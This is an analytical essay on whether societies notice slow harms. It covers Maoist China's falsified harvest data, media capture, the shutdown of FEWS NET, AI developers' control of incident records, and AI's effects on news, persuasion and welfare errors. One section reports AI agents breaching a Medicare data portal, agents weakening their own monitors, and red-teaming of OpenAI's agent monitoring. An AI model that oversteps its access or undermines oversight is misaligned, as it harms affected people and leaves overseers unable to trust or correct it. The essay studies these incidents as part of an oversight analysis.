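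Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, and they want to strengthen it before AI replaces most workers. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because they expect the vote itself to lose influence. Both accounts rely on historical analogy and reasoning about incentives. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, so there is no record of what happens when that share approaches zero.

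Greater wealth might make it easier to look after everyone. If AI made an economy ten times as productive, giving each person today's average income would take only a tenth of output. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies might bid up the price of land and energy until even necessities became expensive. A government could prevent this by reserving land and energy for people, but only if it wanted to.

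### People who vote but do not work

Pensioners are the best everyday evidence against both arguments. Most no longer work, few could threaten a government by rioting, and they receive large sums from the state. Vlandas reports in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe* that nearly 22 percent of people in the European Union are 65 or over and that they are more likely to vote than younger people.

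Britain's Labour government learned that offending pensioners can be politically damaging. In 2024, soon after winning a huge majority, it withdrew a winter heating payment of £200 or £300 from all but the poorest pensioners. CSPA, a pensioners' lobby and so not a neutral source, blames the cut for part of Labour's collapse in the polls. In June 2025 the government restored the payment to most of those who had lost it. But according to The Political Quarterly, the evidence that the British economy is run for the old is mixed, so this one reversal does not show that pensioners usually get their way.

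Pensioners are an imperfect model for people whom AI has replaced, because they have working allies. CSPA mentions relatives who were angry on their grandparents' behalf, and nearly every worker expects to grow old. Most pensioners also paid taxes for decades, which gives them a moral claim that someone who has never had a job would lack. Above all, they vote in countries where the state still needs the labour and taxes of most adults. If that leverage is what keeps elections meaningful, pensioners may depend on other people having it.

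In one respect, people without work in an automated economy would be in a stronger position than pensioners are now. Working voters pay for much of what pensioners receive, and a government may refuse help if giving it would lose more votes among those who pay than refusing it would lose among those who need it. If nearly everyone lived on public payments, few voters would object to them. The opposition would come from the owners of AI companies, who would have few votes but a great deal of money.

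### How long could votes hold?

The Brazilian and American evidence shows that votes can change what governments do even when people's economic value stays the same, and the example of pensioners suggests that votes can still have this effect after people stop working. Votes therefore do more than reflect economic leverage. But all these voters lived in states that needed most of their citizens, so the evidence cannot show that elections would survive if that need disappeared.

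In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the danger is that AI lowers C, the cost of overthrowing an elected government. If elections cost an elite 20 a year in taxes and a coup would cost it 50 a year in strikes and disorder, the elite leaves elections alone. If automated factories and police reduce the cost of a coup to 10, a purely selfish elite will try one, even if it has become ten times richer and would hardly notice the 20. Extra wealth protects people only if those who control it have some concern for others, though even a little may be enough.

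The order in which AI replaces people therefore matters a lot. If most workers lost their jobs but soldiers, judges and tax officials were still human, an elite that wanted to cancel an election would need help from people who could refuse. Norway's experience makes it reasonable to expect a well-established democracy to last for decades in that situation, though Norwegians have never lost all their leverage. Once machines had replaced the soldiers and officials too, the vote would depend on law, habit and the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines. Nothing in history justifies confidence that the vote would last even one generation.

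Elections could also become meaningless without a coup, a possibility that the simple comparison of R and C leaves out. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If taxes on AI companies grew to the share of revenue that oil provides in Norway or Saudi Arabia, where it is about 75 percent, governments would have much less reason to invest in their people. That change would show up in the public accounts while voters could still remove a government that ignored it.

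## What happens when those who cause a harm control the reports of it?

Public reports can warn voters only if the people who compile them tell the truth. During China's famine of 1958–61, officials exaggerated the harvests. The state took grain according to the reported figures, so the exaggeration also left farmers with less of the food they had grown.

### Harvests that existed on paper

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into huge communes. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how officials learned what Mao wanted to hear. He made senior colleagues who had urged caution, including the prime minister Zhou Enlai, confess their mistakes. The cautious leader of Henan province lost his post, while an enthusiast, Ke Qingshi, joined the Politburo.

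Local officials then began competing to report the largest harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a record wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, more than sixty times what Chinese farmers average today. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data overstated that year's crop, by 13 percent in Jilin and by 308 percent in Shandong.

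Suppose a province grows 100 tonnes of grain and the state takes a quarter of the reported harvest. If officials double the figure, as Sichuan's did, the state takes 50 tonnes, or half the real crop. At Shandong's rate of exaggeration, they would report 408 tonnes and owe 102, more than the whole crop. Real quotas did not follow reported harvests this exactly, but in 1959 output fell by 15 percent while the state's grain collection rose by 10 to 15 percent. The political scientist Thomas Bernstein, reviewing a collection of party documents in *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (2013), puts the state's share of the 1959–60 crop at 39.7 percent, a record, though it sold some of this back to rural areas. When officials could not deliver grain that existed only in their reports, they accused villagers of hiding it and had people beaten and tortured to make them reveal where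 it was.

Ambition seems to have made grain collection harsher. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. Excess grain collection was about 3 percent higher under the alternates, and about one more person in every 1,000 died.

Leaders in Beijing knew that the harvest reports were exaggerated, but not by how much. In November 1958 the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for false reporting and guaranteed a harvest of at least 375 million tonnes. The real figure was about 200 million. Mao, worried about what to do with so much grain, proposed planting less, and the area sown fell by about 9 percent in 1959. China's net grain exports that year were 4.16 million tonnes, the highest of the 1950s and 1960s and enough to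 give 20 million people 200 kilos each.

### Nobody left to correct the figures

In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote to Mao criticising the Great Leap Forward and the false reports of crop yields. His letter did not mention famine, but Mao purged him anyway and began a new campaign against "Rightists". It emerged in 1961 that the party had wrongly labelled 70 percent of a group of 3.65 million officials as Rightists.

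Ordinary people tried to write to Mao too. In one county in Guizhou, the party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. A propaganda official who had written to Mao about mass starvation ended up doing hard labour. In a county in Sichuan, where officials were blocking complaints, villagers walked to other counties to post theirs. Bernstein reports that investigators later found letters from ordinary people there had been "fairly accurate".

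Beijing had no other good source of information. The newspapers were full of stories of miraculous harvests. The state had closed the private grain markets, so prices could not jump and reveal a shortage as they had in Bengal. According to Fan and colleagues, the head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial offices to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them.

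The government also denied the famine to the rest of the world, which ruled out foreign aid. Ó Gráda notes that Dwight Perkins, a leading Harvard expert on China, still believed in 1969 that the country had avoided mass starvation. Outsiders could not begin to estimate the deaths until China released population data in the early 1980s.

Those estimates still range from 15 million to 45 million. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who used party archives, arrived at 36 million, according to the History News Network. The highest figure comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who raised another scholar's estimate of 32.5 million by half because local archives recorded more deaths than published county histories. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, objects that Dikötter's figure depends on a normal death rate of only 10 per 1,000, which he finds implausibly low for such a poor country.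 In a population of 650 million, raising the assumed normal rate by one per 1,000 lowers the estimate of excess deaths over four years by 2.6 million.

### What did Beijing know?

Fan and colleagues used each level of government's decisions about grain to infer what it knew. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry peasants. In 1959, provincial officials were already selling back more where the famine was worse, but Beijing did not start taking less from the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and leaders in Beijing did not.

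One weakness of the test is that a government's use of grain reflects its priorities as well as its knowledge. Leaders who knew that peasants were starving, but cared more about cities and exports, would have acted in the same way. In *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Bernstein points out that Mao had condemned starvation and overwork in late 1958, so he should have known what would happen when he revived the same policies after Lushan. Bernstein calls this wilful. Beijing did receive a few reports of shortages in 1959 and told local officials to find their own solutions. Some months later, the officials replied that they had.

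Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, offer another explanation, that the quota system was too inflexible to adjust to the actual harvest. But the state had adjusted before, cutting its collection in Hubei from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million after floods in 1954. This makes it more likely that false figures were a large part of the problem in 1959.

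Ó Gráda's phrase "culpable ignorance" fits the evidence best. Mao probably did not know how many people were dying, because he had punished those who might have told him. In October 1960 he learned that about a million people had died in a single prefecture, Xinyang. He then asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw, which suggests he no longer trusted his officials.

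Relief followed quickly. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million, even though the countryside was left with less food per person than in any other year of the famine. Deaths probably fell partly because the weakest had already died, but earlier relief could have saved millions.

In *Talk At An Enlarged Working Conference Convened By The Central Committee* (1962), a speech to 7,000 officials, Mao said, "Without democracy, you have no understanding of what is happening down below". He also complained that many districts had never received his admission of his own mistakes from the previous June, which he had asked officials to pass on. In *Freedom Favors Development* (1996), Sen observes that Mao valued democracy here only as a source of information and ignored the pressure it puts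 on rulers.

### The price of silence

Elected governments usually cannot order every newspaper to keep quiet, but they may be able to pay for silence. Economists call it media capture when the people the press should watch control what it reports. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out when a government can afford to buy the press's silence.

In their model, *n* news outlets all have proof that the government is bad, and the audience for this story is worth *a*. If every outlet publishes, each earns only *a*/*n*. But if all the others have taken bribes, an outlet that refuses is the only one to publish and earns the full *a*. The government therefore has to pay each outlet as much as it would pay a sole outlet, so silencing the press costs more when there are more outlets.

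Bribes are also costly to deliver, because courts and laws get in the way. If the government must spend τ to give an outlet a benefit worth 1, silencing all of them costs *n*τ*a*. A government that values staying in power at *r* will pay as long as

*n*τ*a* ≤ *r*

Suppose *a* is 10, τ is 2 and *r* is 100. Each outlet costs 20 to silence, so the government can afford to silence five outlets but not six. With six, it bribes none, because one honest report is enough to inform the voters.

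Who owns a news outlet affects how easily a government can influence it. Besley and Prat mention that until 2003 the car maker FIAT's group controlled two of Italy's three biggest national newspapers. A government could please such an owner by restricting car imports, without paying it anything. In Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes. He paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians, which suggests that he considered the media the greatest threat.

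The model also shows why a lack of scandals is hard to interpret. Politicians may be behaving well because the press is independent enough to expose them, or the press may be so obedient that it doesn't report their misconduct.

A large number of news outlets protects against censorship only if they all have the same proof, and often they don't. If only one organisation holds the evidence, a government needs to silence only that one, however many newspapers there are. Reporters can photograph starving people, but establishing a death rate requires a survey, and surveyors usually need permission from the authorities.

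### Famine warnings that governments can switch off

Authorities try to stop or manipulate famine warning systems almost everywhere these systems operate, according to the World Peace Foundation, and de Waal mapped such restrictions in nearly all the recent crises he examined. A government that keeps surveyors out can then dismiss a famine finding for lack of data, as Israel did over Gaza in 2025.

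A donor can also cause a gap in the data. The United States set up the early-warning network FEWS NET in 1985, after famines in Africa. It forecast food shortages about eight months ahead in more than 30 countries, according to Kent's *A US-run system alerts the world to famines*. Context reported that the company managing FEWS NET received an order to stop work on 27 January 2025, during the Trump administration's freeze on foreign aid. The network's website went offline three days later. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the shutdown left only one famine forecasting system, the IPC.

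The purpose was to cut spending on aid, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to hide a famine. But the government that was cutting food aid also paid for the forecasts that would have shown where the cuts did most harm. In February the aid agency's inspector general reported that $489 million of food aid was stuck in ports, in transit and in warehouses. The government dismissed him the day after the report, according to WYSU (2025). The timing does not prove that he was dismissed because of the report, though other officials could easily have concluded that he was.

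FEWS NET resumed work in June after what it called "a brief pause" and Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID's flagship famine warning system, is back online* called a "months-long shutdown". The network still depends on one government, and Devex reported that the State Department was due to take over its management.

### What AI developers know and others do not

Companies, like governments, can hide harm. Many of the harms that AI may cause first appear in a developer's own records, such as logs of what its systems did and tests it ran before release, which journalists cannot photograph. For such harms, AI companies are in a position closer to that of China's provincial officials than to that of a government facing a free press, because they hold the evidence others will use to judge them.

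By mid-October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI was evidently not trying to hide everything, but it chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell whether 19 is most of the cases or a small fraction. A rival that has published none may have safer systems or may be not disclosing its cases.

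Victims can wait months to learn of a harm. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay did little damage here, but in a famine, relief that arrives three months late can miss most of the people it might have saved.

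Developers can also be misinformed, since AI agents have sometimes weakened the systems that were supposed to monitor them. Staff whose careers depend on releasing a product may also have a reason to play down problems, much as Mao's officials did. These cases don't establish that this happens, but the possibility is worth guarding against.

### Letting outsiders in

One remedy is to give independent assessors access to the evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements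 with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's first major findings at Anthropic show both the value and the limits of this access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An outsider without access could not have contradicted the company with as much authority. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The reason is plausible, but readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust.

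Assessors can also get a company to change its practices. The research groups METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents for three weeks. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), the company was not monitoring one important kind of training when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors all such training of its most capable models.

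Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas these assessors work by invitation. Besley and Prat observe that a government can control journalists without bribes by limiting their access to future news, and a developer could put similar pressure on an assessor. METR's public criticism of Anthropic suggests that such pressure has not silenced METR so far. Using more assessors would help only if each could see the important evidence. If four organisations each examine a different part of a company, silencing just one may still be enough to suppress a finding.

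### Duties to report

Laws can require AI developers to disclose incidents that they would rather keep quiet. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) compares two American state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Both require companies to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage the risks of their models. California's law also protects whistleblowers, who might otherwise have to choose, as Chinese officials did, between staying silent and risking their careers.

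Both deadlines are much shorter than the three months Australia waited, but neither law would necessarily have helped. Developers report to state authorities, who have no duty to the Australian government. California's definition of a serious incident also focuses on death, injury and the risk of catastrophe, so a data breach with minor effects might not count. A slow harm could go unreported under such a law because, like chronic hunger, it may never produce a single event that triggers the deadline.

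The penalties are small too. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the $500 million in annual revenue that brings a developer under the law. Damage to a company's reputation may be a stronger deterrent to a cover-up, but only if exposure is likely. Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Because the law requires these audits, the auditors would depend less on a company's goodwill.

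### Where the comparison with China fails

An AI company is much less likely than the Chinese government was to hide a large, visible harm for years, because it cannot send critics to labour camps or close newspapers. Victims can sue it, and a court can order it to hand over documents. Customers and security researchers can sometimes find a fault without the company's records. The Australian prime minister was free to condemn OpenAI in public, and reporters were free to repeat the criticism. A Chinese villager whose letter the police had intercepted had none of these options.

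Investors can also demand the truth. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors in such filings, which gives them a reason to be candid that provincial officials under Mao lacked.

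Competition is less reliable as a safeguard. In Besley and Prat's model, a newspaper can gain readers by publishing a story its rivals suppress, because it has the same proof they do. An AI developer does not normally have another developer's internal records, and may prefer not to draw regulators' attention to a problem that its own systems share. Competition can also justify secrecy, since Anthropic withheld METR's best evidence because competitors might have used it.

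## Could AI weaken the press, elections and protest as warnings of slow harm?

Even if AI developers disclosed every harm they knew of, someone would still have to tell the public and make a government act. That usually happens through the press, election campaigns and protest, all of which AI is now changing. Researchers have run large experiments on news and persuasion, but most claims about AI's effect on protest are forecasts.

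### Fewer readers for the people who find the story

Google now puts an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on how this affects other websites, in which 1,065 American adults installed a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the summaries from a randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for another. Summaries appeared on about two in five searches. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that on those searches people clicked through to websites 0.62 times on average when the extension hid the summary and 0.37 times when it didn't. That is a fall of about 40 percent.

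Links inside the summaries made up for little of this, supplying only about 8 percent of clicks. People who saw summaries did not rate their searches as easier or better. Wang, Gleason and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a second experiment, judging by its title in the references of *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026).

Agarwal and Sen counted only desktop visits, to websites of every kind, so news sites may have lost more or less than 40 percent. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that the summaries cut search traffic to English Wikipedia articles by only about 5 percent. The two results are closer than they look, because the Wikipedia figure includes searches that showed no summary. If summaries appear on two-fifths of searches and cut clicks on those by 40 percent, a typical site loses about 16 percent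 of its search visitors.

Small publishers seem to be losing the most. Between 2024 and 2025 Google sent 60 percent fewer visitors to small publishers and 22 percent fewer to large ones, according to industry figures in *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*. Publishers' total traffic fell by only 6 percent, so readers were still arriving by other routes. AI is not the only cause. Zhao and Berman show in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) that direct visits to news sites were already falling before Google introduced its AI Overviews summaries in May 2024. Business Insider lost 55 percent of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025 and cut 21 percent of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. AI Overviews did not exist for about the first two years of that period.

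The losses of small publishers matter most for slow harms. Besley and Burgess linked government relief in India to newspapers in local languages, which were more likely to cover local events. It is reasonable to expect less local reporting as small publishers lose readers, but the click figures do not measure this. Many small publishers are not local newspapers, and clicks do not show which stories reporters no longer have time to write.

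AI answers might not matter much if they carried the same news to the same people. One in five Britons now uses AI for news, though the BBC still dominates (Ponsford, 2026, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*). Tests of AI's accuracy have had mixed results. When the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines, the chatbots challenged the false claims more often (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims, sometimes after it had published a correction.

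A chatbot can correct a well-known falsehood because someone has already investigated it. But a chatbot that summarises published news cannot reveal that a district's children are going hungry if nobody has reported it. A correct answer can also leave out dissent. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI answers were less varied than ordinary results and cited fewer highly credible sources.

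### What persuasion does to voters' judgement

Voters can punish a government for a slow harm only if they believe that the harm is real and the government is responsible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how easily AI can change such beliefs. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. AI moved their ratings 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours.

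AI's advantage came from the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue. This is a bad sign for public debate about slow harms, because few voters know much about them.

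The effect mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But when Indian voters judged governments on rain and relief, they considered only the year before an election, so a government might need to persuade them only briefly.

Persuasion also requires people to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some of the 3,160 participants received a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. People who use a chatbot for everyday tasks, such as finding recipes and writing emails, seem fairly safe from covert political argument,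 at least on one policy over two months.

The covert chatbot could make up for its weak effect by reaching more people. If every voter used it, average opinion would move by about 1 point. A campaign could match that by getting one voter in twenty to have the open conversation. Even this may be difficult. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain regarded persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. American campaigns were nevertheless trying out AI text messages in the 2026 midterm elections, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (November 2026) that there was still no evidence of large effects outside studies.

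The experiments suggest that AI could weaken voters' ability to judge a government. It probably cannot convince a labourer that he received wages he never got, but it could more easily convince a well-fed voter in another town that the labourer's case was an isolated mistake. Famine relief has usually depended on such well-fed voters. Opposition parties and charities can use the same tools to make the opposite case, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the AI could still favour one side by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for.

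Those companies also partly control how truthful their models are. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its power to mislead. Later corrections reversed the damage, but corrections depend on someone having found out the truth.

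### Protest when nobody needs the protesters

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook that treats surveillance and profiling as threats to the privacy that political participation depends on. The paper does not measure this effect. In Guizhou in the famine years, the police had to find and hold back 100 letters by hand, whereas an AI system could read every message sent in a district and pick out people who complain or plan a meeting. Someone who lives on a state payment may then stay silent for fear of losing it.

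Automated policing would remove the officers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues describe this change as part of gradual disempowerment. The officers' absence would matter most in a confrontation, and slow harms seldom lead to one.

Strikes still cost employers and governments a great deal because most work needs people, but automation would gradually weaken them. Suppose a strike stops all of a company's production, and the company then installs machines that can keep four-fifths of it going without staff. A strike would then cost the company a fifth as much per day, so workers would have to stay out five times as long to do the same damage, losing a full day's pay each day.

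Maharashtra's labourers had little of this power during the drought, and won relief partly by surrounding government offices. This method works only if an official is there, can grant the protesters' demands, and wants to avoid crowds or press coverage. If a website and an automated system replace the local office, protesters may have nobody to surround. This could happen well before machines replace most workers, and a government could prevent it cheaply by keeping officials in local offices and letting them reverse decisions.

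### How AI could make warnings better

AI could also help people notice slow harms earlier. A forecasting model can combine rainfall, grain prices and satellite images of crops and update its estimate every day. This would be most useful where authorities keep surveyors out, since a government cannot easily hide its fields from a satellite. But satellites cannot count deaths, and price data disappear if markets close.

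Even a good forecasting model would produce many false alarms, because famines are rare. Suppose 2 of 100 districts are heading for famine, and a model identifies both but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. About five of its seven warnings would be false. Sending relief to all seven districts may still be worthwhile while it is cheap, but a minister who does not want to pay can cite the false alarms. Better forecasts would also do little for the worst hunger emergencies of 2026, because warnings about them have already been issued.

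Reporters may gain more. With AI, one person at a small newspaper can search thousands of court rulings or spending records for patterns, which used to take a team. If a newsroom's income falls by a tenth but AI halves the cost of an investigation, the newsroom could publish more investigations than before. Whether it will depends on how its owners spend the savings and whether readers see the results.

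AI could also help officials hear from people they now ignore. In a chapter of the handbook, Sharoff considers how AI might put official language into plain words and help people turn everyday experience into clear arguments. An AI system could likewise translate complaints from many languages and show that 300 of them concern the same cancelled ration card. But local officials could block such a system, as Mao's officials blocked villagers' letters. Even when reports do get through, they may not be enough, since Delhi's councillors responded to the prospect of publicity, not to private reports alone. AI that only informs officials will therefore help most where they already want to act.

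Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument for optimism in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but its effects on society to come more slowly, at the pace that people and organisations change. They think existing institutions can provide stability during this period, though they need serious reform. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. For feedback channels, this would mean paying for local reporting, human appeals and independent surveys instead of relying on AI developers to prevent every harm.

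If they are right about the pace of change, governments have time to repair these channels. The argument is less reassuring about harms that build up slowly, because people have no particular day on which to object to a gradual change. The channels also differ in how fast they can change. Google changed how millions of people reach news sites by redesigning a page, and publishers could not slow the change.

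### Wrong decisions, a few thousand at a time

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) observe in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that systemic risks from AI can involve slow erosion as well as sudden collapse. In one of their scenarios, about social welfare, interacting AI agents end up scoring people implicitly. A simpler hypothetical case is enough to test the five conditions for working feedback.

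Suppose a state pays benefits to a million people. Its officials used to stop payments to 3,000 people by mistake each month, and a new AI system wrongly stops payments to 6,000. Over a year, the system cuts off 72,000 people who should have been paid. The table compares this with a single failure that cuts off the same number in one day.

| Condition | 72,000 people in one day | 6,000 people a month |
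|---|---|---|
| People can see the harm | Yes, crowds gather at offices | Hardly, because each person sees one letter |
| Someone is to blame | The agency that runs the system | The agency, its supplier or the claimant |
| A remedy works quickly | Yes, the agency restores the payments | Yes, but only for errors that someone finds |
| The victims count politically | More, because they can act together | Less, because they are scattered and poor |
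| A rival can gain | Yes, at once | Little, until someone proves a pattern |

The harm first becomes hard to see. In a town with 5,000 claimants, mistakes rise from 15 to 30 a month, and the 30 people affected probably don't know one another. Each letter gives a plausible reason, such as a missing document. Some of the 30 will ask a chatbot whether the decision was right, and the answer may be out of date. A ten-week audit of five leading models found persistent errors on civic facts that change over time, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

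The next step to fail is assigning blame. Governments can deflect blame without AI, as Jharkhand's did when a girl died after her family had lost its ration card, but AI makes this easier. The agency can say that it followed the system's recommendation, the supplier can say that the agency's data were wrong, and both can blame the claimant for filling in a form badly. The evidence that would show who was at fault may be in the developer's own records.

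The political conditions fail mainly because the scale of the harm is hidden. An opposition politician has little to gain from 30 separate letters, but a lot to gain from proof that the state wrongly cuts off 72,000 people a year. The condition of a fast remedy is best met, because the agency can restore a payment the next day, whereas nobody can quickly reverse years of poor nutrition. Wrong benefit decisions are therefore an easier problem than stunting, provided that someone makes them visible.

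A law could do part of that work, as India's Supreme Court did with school lunches. It could require the agency to keep paying until a named official has reviewed the case and signed the decision. A claimant could then see at once whether the agency had broken the rule, without proving that an algorithm was wrong. But an official who has to sign hundreds of decisions a day may approve them all unread, so someone would still need to check whether the decisions were right.

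### Why fewer complaints can mean more harm

Agencies often judge a service by the number of complaints. That number depends on two things:

complaints = errors × share of victims who complain

Before the change, 3,000 people a month lost payments by mistake. If 20 percent of them complained, the agency received 600 complaints. The new system makes 6,000 mistakes a month. Suppose the agency has also closed its local offices, and a chatbot now persuades many claimants that the decision was correct, so only 8 percent complain. Complaints then fall by a fifth, to 480, even though errors have doubled, and a minister can truthfully announce the fall.

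The other channels also carry less bad news when they are damaged, which looks like an improvement. A newspaper that has dismissed its welfare reporter cannot publish the stories she would have found, and readers do not miss stories they never knew about. Voters who come to believe the errors are rare will not name them as a concern in a poll. People who stay home because they fear surveillance leave the streets as empty as contented people would.

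The government therefore has to look for wrong decisions without waiting for the victims to speak up, and one way is to check decisions at random. If the system stops 30,000 payments a month and 6,000 of those decisions are wrong, caseworkers who redo 400 randomly chosen cases should find about 80 mistakes, which would put the error rate between roughly 16 and 24 percent. If the old office stopped as many payments in total, its error rate was 10 percent, so even this small sample would reveal the rise. The caseworkers would have to work from the original documents rather than rely on the same AI to check its decisions, because it might repeat its mistakes.

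Comparing two lists of victims can show how many people both have missed. Suppose an advice charity has found 200 people who wrongly lost their payments that month, and 16 of them are among the 480 who complained to the agency. Only 8 percent of the charity's cases complained, so if complainants are equally common among all victims, the total is

480 × 200 ÷ 16 = 6,000

People who complain to the agency are probably also more likely to visit a charity. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate of the number of victims too low.

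Household surveys avoid this problem because interviewers ask a random sample of people whether they have lost a payment and why. In India, a household survey found far more child wasting than childcare staff had recorded.

Researchers can also test the warning channels directly. Google's head of search had said that clicks to websites were stable and their quality was rising. Agarwal and Sen checked this without the company's data by recording activity in people's own browsers, and found fewer clicks and no gain in quality. Similarly, an auditor could count how many reporters attend local benefit tribunals each year, or file test complaints with known answers and time how long the agency takes to correct them. These measurements need money and legal access that the agency under review cannot withdraw. Otherwise they could stop as suddenly as FEWS NET's famine forecasts did.
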